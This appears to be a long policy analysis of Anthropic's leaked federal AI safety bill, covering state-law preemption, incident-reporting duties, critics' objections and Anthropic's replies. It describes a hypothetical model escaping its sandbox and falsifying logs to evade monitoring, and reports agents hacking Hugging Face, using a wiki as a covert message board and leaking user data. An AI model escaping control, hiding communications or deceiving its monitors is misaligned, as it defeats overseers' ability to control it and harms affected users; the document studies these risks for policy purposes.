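Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against applicants or workers. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and a public summary of the results. The city's audits should have survived the draft, because the duty falls on employers and employment agencies that use the tools, and by Rijo's account the draft did not affect rules on use. The law is a closer case than the Illinois one because its requirements resemble third-party evaluation and public disclosure, two of the subjects the draft barred states from regulating.

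Most state lawsuits under general law would also have survived. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks its agents had carried out. Under the draft, a suit for money based on common-law liability or consumer protection could have gone ahead, but a state court could not have suspended the model because of catastrophic risk.

### Displaced, kept or unclear

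The table applies the published descriptions of the draft to each law and proposal. An entry is "unclear" if those descriptions differ in a way that changes the answer.

| State law or proposal | Under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and transparency reports (SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315) | Displaced | These are disclosure rules for frontier developers, and Hashim names all three laws as preempted |
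| Incident reports (SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315) | Displaced | Incident reporting is one of the three closed subjects |
| Annual audit (SB 315) | Displaced | Third-party evaluation is a closed subject |
| Risk reports and 120-day evaluations (Massachusetts, not enacted) | Displaced | Both disclosure and third-party evaluation |
| 48-hour incident deadline (California, proposed) | Displaced | Stricter state rules on incident reporting were barred |
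| State power to order an emergency shutdown (California, proposed) | Displaced | States could not suspend a model on catastrophic-risk grounds |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Unclear | "Safety disclosure" would cover them, "public disclosure" would not |
| Ownership statement and fee (RAISE Act) | Unclear | A disclosure, but about owners and contacts rather than safety |
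| Registry and standards for auditors (AB 1405, SB 813) | Unclear | Close to third-party evaluation, but Anthropic said it wanted states to keep a role in evaluator standards |
| Proof that a developer can shut its model down (California, proposed) | Unclear | Outside the three subjects, yet Anthropic thought the text needed correcting on this point |
| Limits on using AI to design AI (California, proposed) | Unclear | Outside the three subjects, but a court might treat a limit as a suspension |
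| Summaries of training data (AB 2013) | Unclear | The answer depends on the exact wording of the disclosure subject |
| Whistleblower protections (SB 53, SB 315) | Kept | Cimino lists whistleblower laws among those that stay |
| Companion chatbot safeguards (SB 243) | Kept | Child safety and consumer protection; only the duty to publish is in doubt |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Kept | Privacy law |
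| Illinois ban on discriminatory AI in hiring | Kept | Civil-rights law that binds employers |
| New York City audits of hiring tools | Kept | A rule on companies that use AI, not on developers |
| Laws against sexually explicit deepfakes | Kept | Outside the three subjects |

Only parts of the frontier laws belong in the "displaced" rows. SB 53 would still have protected a California engineer from retaliation for telling the attorney general about a hidden danger. But much of the reporting it now protects concerns breaches of SB 53 itself, and without the duty to publish and follow a framework, there would have been fewer breaches to report. The whistleblower rules would then have mainly protected reports of serious danger.

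### An escape that harms nobody

Incident reporting is the easiest duty to compare across these laws because each one specifies who must be told what, and by when. Suppose it is 9 a.m. on Monday, 6 March 2028, when every duty in the three state laws has taken effect. Engineers at a large frontier developer find that a model doing routine coding work inside the company has broken out of its restricted environment and connected to an outside server. They cut the connection. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged.

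This may not count as a safety incident under the California and New York laws, though most people would call it one. Both states use the same four-part definition. The first three parts cover theft or misuse of model weights that results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. None of these three applies, because no harm has occurred.

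The fourth part does not require harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Whether the developer must report an escape therefore depends on how the model got out. The developer has nothing to report if the model used an unpatched software flaw and left a plain trail in the logs, but probably does if the model falsified the logs so that the monitoring system would miss the connection. This is odd, because both statutes list a model's evasion of its developer's control among the routes to catastrophe.

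Say that the model did falsify the logs and that the engineers grasp at once how serious this is. The developer then has these deadlines:

- New York's office in the Department of Financial Services must have a report by nine on Thursday morning, 9 March.
- The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Illinois attorney general must have theirs by the same hour, assuming that Illinois, which modeled its law on the other two, defines an incident as they do.
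- California's Office of Emergency Services can wait until 21 March.

If the outside server had belonged to a hospital and the model had put patients in imminent danger, the California and New York laws would also have required the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority by Tuesday morning.

If an escape involved no deception, California and New York might still learn of it. Both states require large developers to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and a careful company would presumably mention the escape in one. The company writes these summaries itself, and by default the next one could come three months after the escape.

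Under Anthropic's draft, the report would have gone to the Department of Commerce within days, but the draft's time limits were unfinished, so its exact deadline can't be compared with those in state law. If the containment provisions that Hashim praised included a duty to report, the draft would have been more likely than state law to bring an escape without deception to a government's attention. However, state agencies would have lost their own right to be told.

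States can broaden a definition that is too narrow. California's panel recommended broader incident reporting with a 48-hour deadline, which would move the deadline in this example to Wednesday morning. Under the draft, California could have made neither change, and only Congress could have closed a gap in the federal definition.

The state laws already contain a way to avoid duplicate reports without preemption. New York's office may recognize a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that chooses this route satisfies New York's requirement by following the federal rule and sending the state a copy of each report when it notifies the federal authorities. If the federal rule later falls short, the office must withdraw the recognition. California has a similar provision, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. A company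 worried only about duplicate reports could have gotten most of the relief it wanted from a strong federal rule that the states recognized. For incident reports, preemption made a practical difference mainly where the federal rule was weaker than a state's, or where a state refused to recognize it or wanted to go further.

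## The safety advocates' case against the draft

The harshest critics of Anthropic's draft were people who wanted a federal AI safety law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the text made him "viscerally angry", according to Hashim of the publication Transformer. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly, also criticized it. Anthropic, "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab", was on the defensive within four days of the leak (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*).

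Several of these critics could accept preemption in principle. They objected to how little the public would have received for it.

### The terms of the exchange

Congress has never required frontier developers to publish safety plans or report dangerous incidents, so those duties come only from states.

The federal government still had some power over frontier models. On 12 June 2026, as Bullock recounts, the Trump administration used export-control law to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. The White House had also ordered a program, led by the National Security Agency, to test models for offensive cyber capabilities before release, but participation was voluntary. The only binding rules written for frontier safety were therefore the states'.

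Giving up those rules could still be a good bargain. In July Bullock called the one-to-one preemption he favored "a very reasonable compromise". He expected most of the AI safety community to support the June House draft, or at least stop opposing it, if its sponsors could show that its preemption went no further than that.

Anthropic had set itself a similar test. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Cimino says the company has held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety law only if it passes "a very strong federal standard". Both sides thus agreed that a strong federal standard could justify preemption, but Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic that the draft provided one.

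Hashim mostly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act. The two texts would have displaced roughly the same state laws, but Anthropic's required less in return, since evaluators needed no license and the government had to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Bullock also judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though he called it reasonable. This comparison is the best-supported part of the critics' case because anyone can check it against the two texts, but it doesn't establish whether the draft would improve on existing law.

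Calvin argued that the draft would probably make it harder than under existing law to get a court order blocking or restricting a frontier model. If he was right, the public would have lost something important in addition to the displaced state rules. But the draft also included 180-day assessments, which no state had enacted, and security and containment provisions that Hashim considered better than the FRONTIER Act's. Compared only with the state laws of October 2026, the draft was not clearly a net loss.

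The critics' case is stronger over the long term. Bullock worried mainly that the June House draft would block stricter state laws in the future, and that concern applies here too. He also noted that state AI laws had proved much easier to pass than federal ones. A federal law that barred states from legislating on the subject might therefore leave a "good-but-ultimately-inadequate" set of rules in place indefinitely.

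Suppose that in 2027, when the strictest state rule in force is an annual audit, Congress requires evaluations every 180 days. The public would be better protected at first. But if several states would otherwise have required evaluations every 60 days by 2029, the federal rule would by then leave the public less protected, and Congress would have to pass another law to catch up.

Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, said that if Congress preempts many state safety laws, "the least you can do" is create a federal regime that can evolve. The draft fell short of that. By Hashim's account, it would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would have needed a new act of Congress. This part of the objection is based on the draft's text, but estimating how much would be lost through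 preemption requires a forecast of what state legislatures would have done.

### What had changed since July

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act in the first half of the summer. By the time Anthropic last edited its own draft, on 29 September, several AI models had escaped their developers' control.

In the most serious incident, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that provides infrastructure for AI developers, according to *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a paper from LawAI, the legal research group where Bullock works. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also taken over a German wiki to use as a covert message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and broken into a nonpublic Medicare portal run by the Australian government. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for frontier AI development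 to slow down.

Politicians were also asking for more. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm (a duty of care) and to let the federal government block unsafe models. Their bill would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, shortly before the leak, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

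Hashim thought this made the draft's weakness much harder to excuse. The FRONTIER Act dated from a time when few politicians were thinking about AI safety, and a bill written in late September should have gone beyond it. Roll Call had reported at the time of the June House draft that one safety group thought even that draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", and Anthropic was now offering less than that draft's successor.

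Mowshowitz went further, saying that Anthropic seemed content with a compromise that he would "now find unacceptable even if the terms were good". The draft's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, borrowed California's thresholds for casualties and damage, which he regards as a settlement between people who wanted lower numbers and an industry that wanted higher ones. In his view, incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had shifted the balance of power, so nobody had to keep honoring that settlement, which would make even an exact copy of California's thresholds a concession.

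Hashim also wrote that stronger state laws were "imminent", which was partly a guess, since the stricter measures in Massachusetts and California were still only proposals in early December. But the argument requires only that states were more likely than Congress to tighten the rules over the next few years, and their record so far suggested that they were.

The timing argument also drew on Anthropic's own forecasts. Hashim pointed out that Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, had recently said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might arrive in 2027. A company that takes this possibility seriously has especially strong reason to want rules that regulators can revise quickly, yet Anthropic's draft left revision to Congress. This criticism rests on the draft's rigidity and Clark's public statement, and does not require his forecast to be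 right or assume anything about Anthropic's hidden motives.

### The draft as an opening offer

Although the discussion draft had no sponsor and no legal force, the critics feared that it would influence an eventual law. Mowshowitz described it as a "template or anchor", a text that others would copy from or measure their own demands against.

Safety advocates worry that the draft weakens the bargaining position of legislators who want stricter rules. Suppose one senator wants to require developers to obtain a license before releasing a frontier model, and another wants to require only that they publish a safety plan. Anthropic, the large developer best known for warning about catastrophe, proposes something in between, without a license. The second senator can now say that even Anthropic does not think licenses are necessary, and the first senator's position becomes the extreme one, although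 nobody has argued against it. A similar draft from a company known for opposing regulation would have had less effect, because people would have discounted it.

Cimino said the draft did not include everything Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law. Mowshowitz replied that this did not help, because everyone in Washington understands that a circulated bill is a request rather than a full wish list, and he was worried about what Anthropic was requesting.

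The offices that received Anthropic's draft were also already working on AI safety and could use the text. The Senate talks were the most likely route to a federal law in 2026, though Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, that senators disagreed about how far to go. Hashim feared that a weak law passed then would prevent stronger regulation later, because Congress would consider the matter settled.

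All of this is plausible, but it is a prediction about how legislators behave, and nobody has identified an office that lowered its demands after reading the draft. Legislators could also compare proposals with the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors responded to criticism by narrowing its preemption clause within seven weeks of publishing the first version. The leak may even have reversed the effect, since any office that copied Anthropic's language after 16 October would have been using language that safety advocates had publicly rejected. The bargaining argument was probably strongest while the draft was still secret and the few offices that had it were hearing mainly from Anthropic. The argument also gives advocates a good reason for attacking an unfinished document so loudly.

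### Business interest or fear of the executive

The critics disagreed most about why Anthropic had written the draft this way. Hashim thought it read like "business interests winning out" over the company's professed concern for safety. Mowshowitz, writing about the limits on the government's power to block a model, thought Anthropic was choosing to put its business interests first.

Anthropic did have a lot at stake. In June 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court, which had blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The Fable 5 order came the same month. A company in this position has an obvious commercial reason to make the government prove its case to a judge before taking a product off the market.

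Hashim thought Anthropic was acting partly out of self-interest and partly in self-defense. He described the company as the target of a "capricious executive branch" and said it had turned to protecting itself. He also quoted an earlier post in which Mowshowitz said Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. Neither writer thought the fear was baseless, and Mowshowitz said he took the potential for abuse seriously. But they thought Anthropic had based its proposal for the whole industry on its own bad experience.

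Bullock suggested a motive other than self-interest for limiting executive power, and his July essay shows why someone with no stake in Anthropic might want such limits. He criticized the Fable 5 order as an improvised and possibly legally unsound use of powers that Congress had not designed for AI, and said it gave the company no due process. He left open whether the security concern behind the order was justified. Someone who shared his objections could want a court involved even if the next target were one of Anthropic's competitors.

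The draft cannot settle this disagreement, because a selfish company and a principled one might both have asked for judicial review. Fear of the executive branch could even explain why the draft omits licenses for evaluators, since a hostile Commerce Department could use its licensing power to punish an evaluator that cleared a disfavored company's model.

Worry about an erratic White House explains the provisions on state law less well, because a company with that worry does not need to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Anthropic may have wanted a single national decision-maker for such a drastic step, or fewer authorities able to interrupt its business. Choosing between those explanations requires evidence about the company's deliberations, and the critics had none.

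Anthropic's motives don't affect how well the bill would have worked, but they do matter for deciding how far to trust the company the next time it endorses a bill. As Hashim explains, Anthropic has long justified building frontier models partly by the influence this gives it in Washington, which it could use to argue for adequate safety policy. If it uses that influence to support a weak law, the justification becomes much less convincing, whatever the company's reasons were.

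### Who should write the rules

Brian Merchant, a technology critic who writes the newsletter Blood in the Machine, attacked the draft from outside the AI safety movement, whose trust in the labs' warnings he does not share. He wrote that Anthropic's own staff and executives had drummed up the fear of extinction that the bill was meant to calm. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) objected to a company proposing its own regulation at all. He called the draft a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it.

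Some of his details are wrong or overstated. He presumed that the bill would protect Anthropic from liability, but according to Cimino it preserved common-law claims and its risk threshold released no one from liability. He wrote that it would force the company to change "precisely nothing", which overlooks the mandatory outside assessments. He also said the government could not have intervened over any of the summer's incidents, because none had caused mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. But the draft's test was whether a model posed an imminent risk of such harm, and a model may pose that risk even if it has done little damage.

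Merchant's objection to the process holds despite these mistakes because it depends little on the draft's text. Companies and campaign groups often give legislators draft language, and elected members still decide what to introduce. But Anthropic circulated this draft in confidence, so the people whose state laws it would have displaced could not respond until it leaked. Merchant gave the bill almost no chance of passing in that form. He thought it could still do harm by letting Anthropic look responsible and weakening the political will for stricter rules. This is close to the bargaining argument and just as hard to verify.

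The critics would therefore have wanted different things from a second draft. Giving a federal agency power to update the rules could meet Purser's condition. Bullock already thought the text reasonable, and licensing evaluators would have addressed one of his main complaints. Hashim wanted a stronger bill than July's, and Mowshowitz had come to reject even the kind of compromise the draft represented. Merchant would still have objected to a better draft because Anthropic had written it.

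## How Anthropic answered, from October to December 2026

Anthropic defended the draft bill when it leaked, promised within days to rewrite the part on preemption, and by December was calling that part too broad. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still maintained that the company's position on regulation had not changed.

### What Anthropic had said about state laws

Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium of 2025, including in a New York Times opinion article that June. Four months later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) explained that he had opposed it because it would have stopped the states from acting "without offering a federal alternative". He did not object to preemption itself. In the same statement he wrote that "a uniform federal approach is preferable to a patchwork of state laws", and that Anthropic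 supported SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

The statement was partly an appeal to the Trump administration, and it listed at length the subjects on which Anthropic and the White House agreed. Amodei may have emphasized a national standard so heavily because he was addressing the administration. But Anthropic had also endorsed the California law and helped shape it, by proposing an early version of the exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

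Amodei has since claimed a larger part for Anthropic. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he said the company had played "a key role" in SB 53 and other state laws when this was politically dangerous for it. He also said it had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. In December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he added that Anthropic had worked on a replacement for SB 1047 (a stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024), talked with governors and supported tighter laws in several states. Much of this happened in private and rests on his word, but Anthropic was publicly defending its endorsement of SB 53 a year before the leak.

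On 10 June 2026, while President Trump was pressing Congress to supersede state AI rules, Anthropic asked Congress not to do so without a "rigorous" federal law on "catastrophic AI risks" (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). The company also wanted Congress to require independent safety tests of developers' most powerful models. Anthropic had also asked that summer for a narrow preemption clause, so it now had two conditions for accepting preemption: a strong federal law and a limited override. Cimino later dated the first condition to 2024. In his October 2025 statement, Amodei objected only that the moratorium offered no federal alternative, and did not specify how strong one would have to be.

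A company with this position could write a bill that overrode some state law without contradicting itself, unless the federal rules were weak or the preemption clause was broad. Critics mainly said the draft's federal rules were too weak, and Anthropic eventually admitted that the preemption clause was too broad.

### From "sensible policies" to a promised rewrite

Anthropic at first defended the bill without admitting anything. A spokesperson told Politico for its 16 October report, "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The spokesperson also said the bill represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework.

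Around 18 October, after a weekend of criticism, Cimino still argued for some preemption in the post that Mowshowitz quotes, but said Anthropic would update its language "to better match the intentions" of the framework. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement, about two days earlier, that the bill represented the framework. By 20 October, Stanciuc was reporting that Anthropic had admitted the wording was "not precise enough".

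Cimino argued that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that in exchange the country should get a policy "generally stronger and broader" than individual states can put in place. That standard is hard to meet if he meant what states could enact, not only what they had enacted so far. The Massachusetts Senate had already gone further in July, at least on frequency, with outside evaluations every four months instead of the draft's every 180 days.

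He gave public disclosure of testing and incident reporting as examples of subjects where common federal standards make sense. The draft had closed both subjects to the states, along with third-party evaluation, which he left out. A few sentences later he named standards for independent evaluators as an area where states should keep an important role. The omission may mean little, because he introduced his examples with the words "areas like", but evaluation looks like the subject Anthropic was most willing to return to the states.

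It is unclear how much power this would have given back to the states, because setting standards for evaluators is different from requiring evaluations. For example, California might license AI auditors and want them to examine every large developer's models every 60 days. If states kept only the power over standards, California could decide who is qualified to assess a model but would have to accept the federal timetable.

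Cimino's other concession has a similar limit. He said states should have a role in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model, so a state could presumably require a working off switch. But it might still be unable to order a company to use the switch, because the draft separately barred states from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Cimino's answer on preemption did not mention that bar.

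He said openly that one reason for keeping some preemption was to win votes. Some members of Congress, he wrote, have "deep reservations" about passing a law that does not constrain regulation at the state or federal level, and Anthropic had to address their concerns if it wanted to help a bill pass. This may be good advice on passing a bill, but it conflicts with the idea of preemption as a narrow scalpel, because a clause meant to win over reluctant members has to displace enough state law to matter to them.

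Mowshowitz responded only briefly to Anthropic's answer on preemption. He preferred it to Anthropic insisting that it had fully meant the clause, but still found it unacceptable because the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic itself had demanded. He argued elsewhere that the draft made it too hard to block a model and set the risk thresholds too high. A better preemption clause would have taken less from the states, but it could not have satisfied him by itself, because he would still have considered the federal rules too weak.

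A week later, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, his overall verdict on the draft was milder than his tone. He judged it better than the FRONTIER Act on some points and worse on others. He did not think it was clearly better than having no federal law, because it would have displaced so much state law.

### Nuclear plants and heart catheters

Cimino also wrote that preemption is a common feature of the federal system, citing the Atomic Energy Act and the federal rules for high-risk medical devices. He is right that it is common, and he did not say that an AI law should copy either example. But the leading Supreme Court cases show that preemption in both fields is far from narrow and comes with a kind of federal control that the draft bill lacked.

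The federal government licenses every commercial nuclear reactor. In 1976, California stopped approving new nuclear plants until a state commission could find that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. Two utilities sued. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal government had occupied the whole field of nuclear safety, apart from limited powers it had expressly given to the states, so a state could not ban new plants out of fear of radiation. The Court upheld California's ban because it accepted that the purpose was economic. Plants with nowhere to put their waste might have to close, and customers would bear the cost.

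An AI law modeled on nuclear law would displace every state rule aimed at catastrophic risk, rather than only rules on listed subjects. Anthropic's draft was considerably narrower, but one part of it worked like nuclear law. According to Hashim, the ban on suspending a model applied when a state acted on catastrophic-risk grounds, so whether a state could suspend a model would have depended on its reason for doing so.

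If a model leaked patients' medical records and could also help someone make a biological weapon, the ban probably wouldn't have applied to a state that suspended it over the leaks, but it would have applied to one that suspended it over the weapon. A careful legislature would have given the leaks as its reason. The Court said in 1983 that examining legislators' motives is often unsatisfactory, and it took California's stated purpose largely at face value. If judges treated an AI law the same way, the ban might, after a good deal of litigation, have stopped fewer suspensions than its wording suggests.

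The second nuclear case is about lawsuits. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee fuel plant in Oklahoma, was contaminated with plutonium in 1974 and died in a car crash the same month. Her father sued the company on behalf of her estate, and a jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Kerr-McGee argued that the punitive damages amounted to state regulation of nuclear safety. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled against the company five to four. The majority admitted that it was awkward to forbid a state to regulate nuclear safety while letting a jury punish a company for unsafe conduct, but concluded that Congress had been willing to accept this.

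*Silkwood* is a much better precedent for people harmed by AI than *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Court threw out a patient's claims over a burst heart catheter. The draft bill was closer to *Silkwood* because it kept state common law, so Cimino's medical-device example is a poor match for his own draft.

*Riegel* also shows how much federal review came before state law was preempted. The statute forbids states to impose requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews whether a device is safe and effective before anyone may sell it. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each such review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let a patient sue over a pacemaker that reached the market by a quicker route, in which the FDA spent about 20 hours checking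 mainly that a device was equivalent to one already on sale. That route imposed no safety requirements specific to the pacemaker, so there were none for the patient's claims to add to.

Under the draft, no federal agency would have decided whether a model was safe. Developers could hire and pay their own evaluators, and by Hashim's account the Commerce Department could not set standards for what counts as a safe model. In Cimino's two examples, states yielded to federal agencies that must approve a reactor before it runs and a high-risk medical device before doctors use it. Under the draft, states would have yielded to a system of disclosure and outside assessment. His examples therefore support the critics, who complained about the exchange, more than they support Anthropic.

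Nuclear and medical device law also let the federal agency return some authority to the states. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can agree to let states regulate certain radioactive materials, though not reactors, and the FDA can exempt a stricter state rule on a device from preemption. A similar provision in an AI law could let the Commerce Department approve, say, a state's shorter deadline for incident reports without a new act of Congress. Published accounts of Anthropic's draft don't mention such a provision, which would be easy to add to a revised draft.

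### Amodei's first reply

Amodei joined the dispute later in October, after Nathan Calvin of Encode had published a list of nine things that made him doubt what sort of company Anthropic was. The list included Anthropic's spending on computing power, a weakening of its voluntary safety commitments and, last, the draft bill. Calvin objected that the draft would preempt significant parts of state law and that its language seemed designed to keep states from blocking dangerous deployments.

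In the long reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei thanked Calvin for his work and accepted that some of his examples were mistakes. He agreed that three items, including the draft bill, "could have been handled better", and he took responsibility for them. He disagreed with the rest of the argument and thought that the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, first among them its work on SB 53, far outweighed the items on Calvin's list.

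Amodei conceded less than Cimino did. His phrase left open whether he thought anything was wrong with the bill's text, since a company can handle a sound bill badly, for instance by circulating it in secret.

### A floor in most areas

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined the law he wanted from Congress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It had five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and government control over the pace of frontier development. On preemption, he wrote that any federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He gave the urgency of the situation as his reason.

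In June, Anthropic had treated a rigorous federal law as the condition for overriding state law. In November, Amodei wanted a much more demanding federal law and wanted states to be able to exceed most of it. If Congress enacted his five elements and required outside testing twice a year, the June position would have allowed Congress to stop Massachusetts from requiring tests every four months, while the November position would normally let the state require them.

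"Normally" is needed because Amodei qualifies his statement with "primarily" and "most areas". Just before that, he describes preemption as preventing states from making their own laws "in these areas", meaning his five elements, so "most areas" probably means most of the five. The first element includes disclosure of serious incidents, and the second includes outside testing. A bill that set a ceiling on those two elements and a floor on the other three would arguably fit his words, and it would bar states from legislating on nearly the same subjects as the leaked draft does. Given how the passage begins, he probably did not mean this, but a legislator who wanted a ceiling could quote it.

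In the essay, Amodei took a firmer position on lawsuits than Cimino, who had said only that the draft preserved the role of state common law. Amodei wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that they should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. An AI law written on that principle could not produce the result in *Riegel*.

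In the essay, Amodei also asked for stronger federal rules than the draft had contained. According to passages quoted by Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block internal training as well as public releases. The draft required no license and dealt only with imminent risk. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter written partly for investors, thought two of the five elements together came close to a license to train a frontier model. The October bargain had offered modest federal rules in exchange for giving up some state law, and Amodei now asked the states to give up much less.

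Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and would take control in January. That weakened Cimino's October argument about members who would not vote for a bill without preemption, since fewer of their votes would be needed. As Parekh points out, a bill setting mostly a floor for state laws put Amodei squarely against the Trump administration's push to curtail state AI laws. Amodei may have changed his terms because the votes had changed, because the summer's incidents had alarmed him, or because the critics had persuaded him. The essay mentions only the urgency. President Trump would still have to sign any bill, so supporters of preemption have some bargaining power left.

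Mowshowitz, who had rejected Cimino's answer in October, strongly agreed with Amodei on the floor and liability. He would accept at most a very narrow preemption of state frontier rules, covering only the specific things a federal law already addresses. He was more open to preemption on ordinary questions such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety. The draft bill did almost the reverse, leaving child safety to the states and taking over frontier safety. Civil-rights and children's groups would presumably prefer the draft's approach to his, so rewriting the clause to please one set of critics could easily anger another.

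### "Too broad"

Amodei returned to the draft itself on Monday, 7 December. EconoTimes reported his remarks but did not name anyone he was answering. In much of the remarks it reported, he defended his record on state laws, which suggests that someone had challenged that record.

He said some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach to advanced AI. He said his team went beyond the task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document, and that its language on preemption was too broad. He said he had not read the text himself, and he acknowledged mistakes in the process. He described the document as short of a formal bill and said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

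In October, Cimino had said that policymakers wanted to see the framework as a bill, so the team drafted one as the offices had asked. Both men agree that Congress asked first, but Cimino presented drafting the bill as part of the team's job, while Amodei presented it as overstepping that job.

The critics had argued about Anthropic's motives without evidence of how the company had reached its decisions. Amodei's account is the first such evidence, although he has the most reason to give a favorable one. It is believable that the head of a company that size had not read a 37-page discussion draft. If so, he is less likely to have personally chosen to trade away state law for commercial reasons. That would not explain why his staff wrote a broad clause when company policy called for a narrow one. It would also mean that the spokesperson endorsed the bill in October as Anthropic's policy when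 the chief executive did not know what was in it.

Anthropic may have modeled the broad clause on the one in the FRONTIER Act, since a complete bill needs a preemption clause and that one was recent and had support from both parties. Hashim found that the draft handled preemption much as that act does, except that it also banned states from suspending a model. It is unclear from Amodei's reported remarks whether he objected only to this ban or to the rest of the clause as well. If he objected only to the ban, Anthropic could fix the draft by deleting it. If he also thought the rest was too broad, it is hard to see how he could support the preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act, which was still the main AI safety bill before Congress.

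His claim that Anthropic's position had not changed is true of its general support for federal safety rules, which goes back at least to 2025. It is true of state law only if one ignores the November essay, because letting Congress override states once it passes a strong enough law is different from usually letting states go further than federal law, no matter how strong it is.

No revised text appears to have become public by 8 December, seven weeks after Cimino promised one. In the summer Obernolte and Trahan had also taken seven weeks to replace their first preemption clause with a narrower one, and they had a whole bill to rewrite. Anthropic may no longer have wanted to publish a revision, because Cimino had promised to match the wording to the June framework, which would have been out of date once Amodei asked for a floor.

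In December, Amodei said he would personally join lobbying on AI policy in the states and in Washington over the coming months. EconoTimes also reported that Anthropic could help lawmakers assess bills against its stated principles. Massachusetts offered an early opportunity, since its negotiators had until 5 January to decide whether to keep the four-month evaluations that Anthropic's draft would have overridden.

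## One national rule or continued state authority

By December 2026, Amodei wanted Congress to let states go further than federal law on most AI safety questions. President Trump had wanted a single national rule since well before Anthropic wrote its draft bill, and many Republicans in Congress agreed with him. The draft bill would set a single national rule for frontier safety, as Trump wanted, but preserve state authority over nearly everything else.

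### The case for one rule

In November 2025, Trump called for "one Federal Standard" on AI to replace fifty sets of state rules. Jung (2026) quotes the remark in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* and notes that Trump's executive order a month later aimed for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Trump was asking for a rule that was both uniform and light, but some supporters of a uniform rule do not want a light one.

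David Sacks, an investor then advising Trump on AI, pointed out that a company may design a model in one state, train it in a second, run it on servers in a third and sell it everywhere. He called this plainly interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. Congress does have that power, but states may also regulate goods that cross their borders, within limits, until Congress decides otherwise. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in tight confinement, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.

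Supporters of a national rule also complain that one large state ends up making policy for the whole country. A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for California, so it follows California's rules everywhere, and voters in Ohio have no say in them. Some who are more sympathetic to California's law agree about its reach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds that how California carries out SB 53 affects AI governance across the country and abroad.

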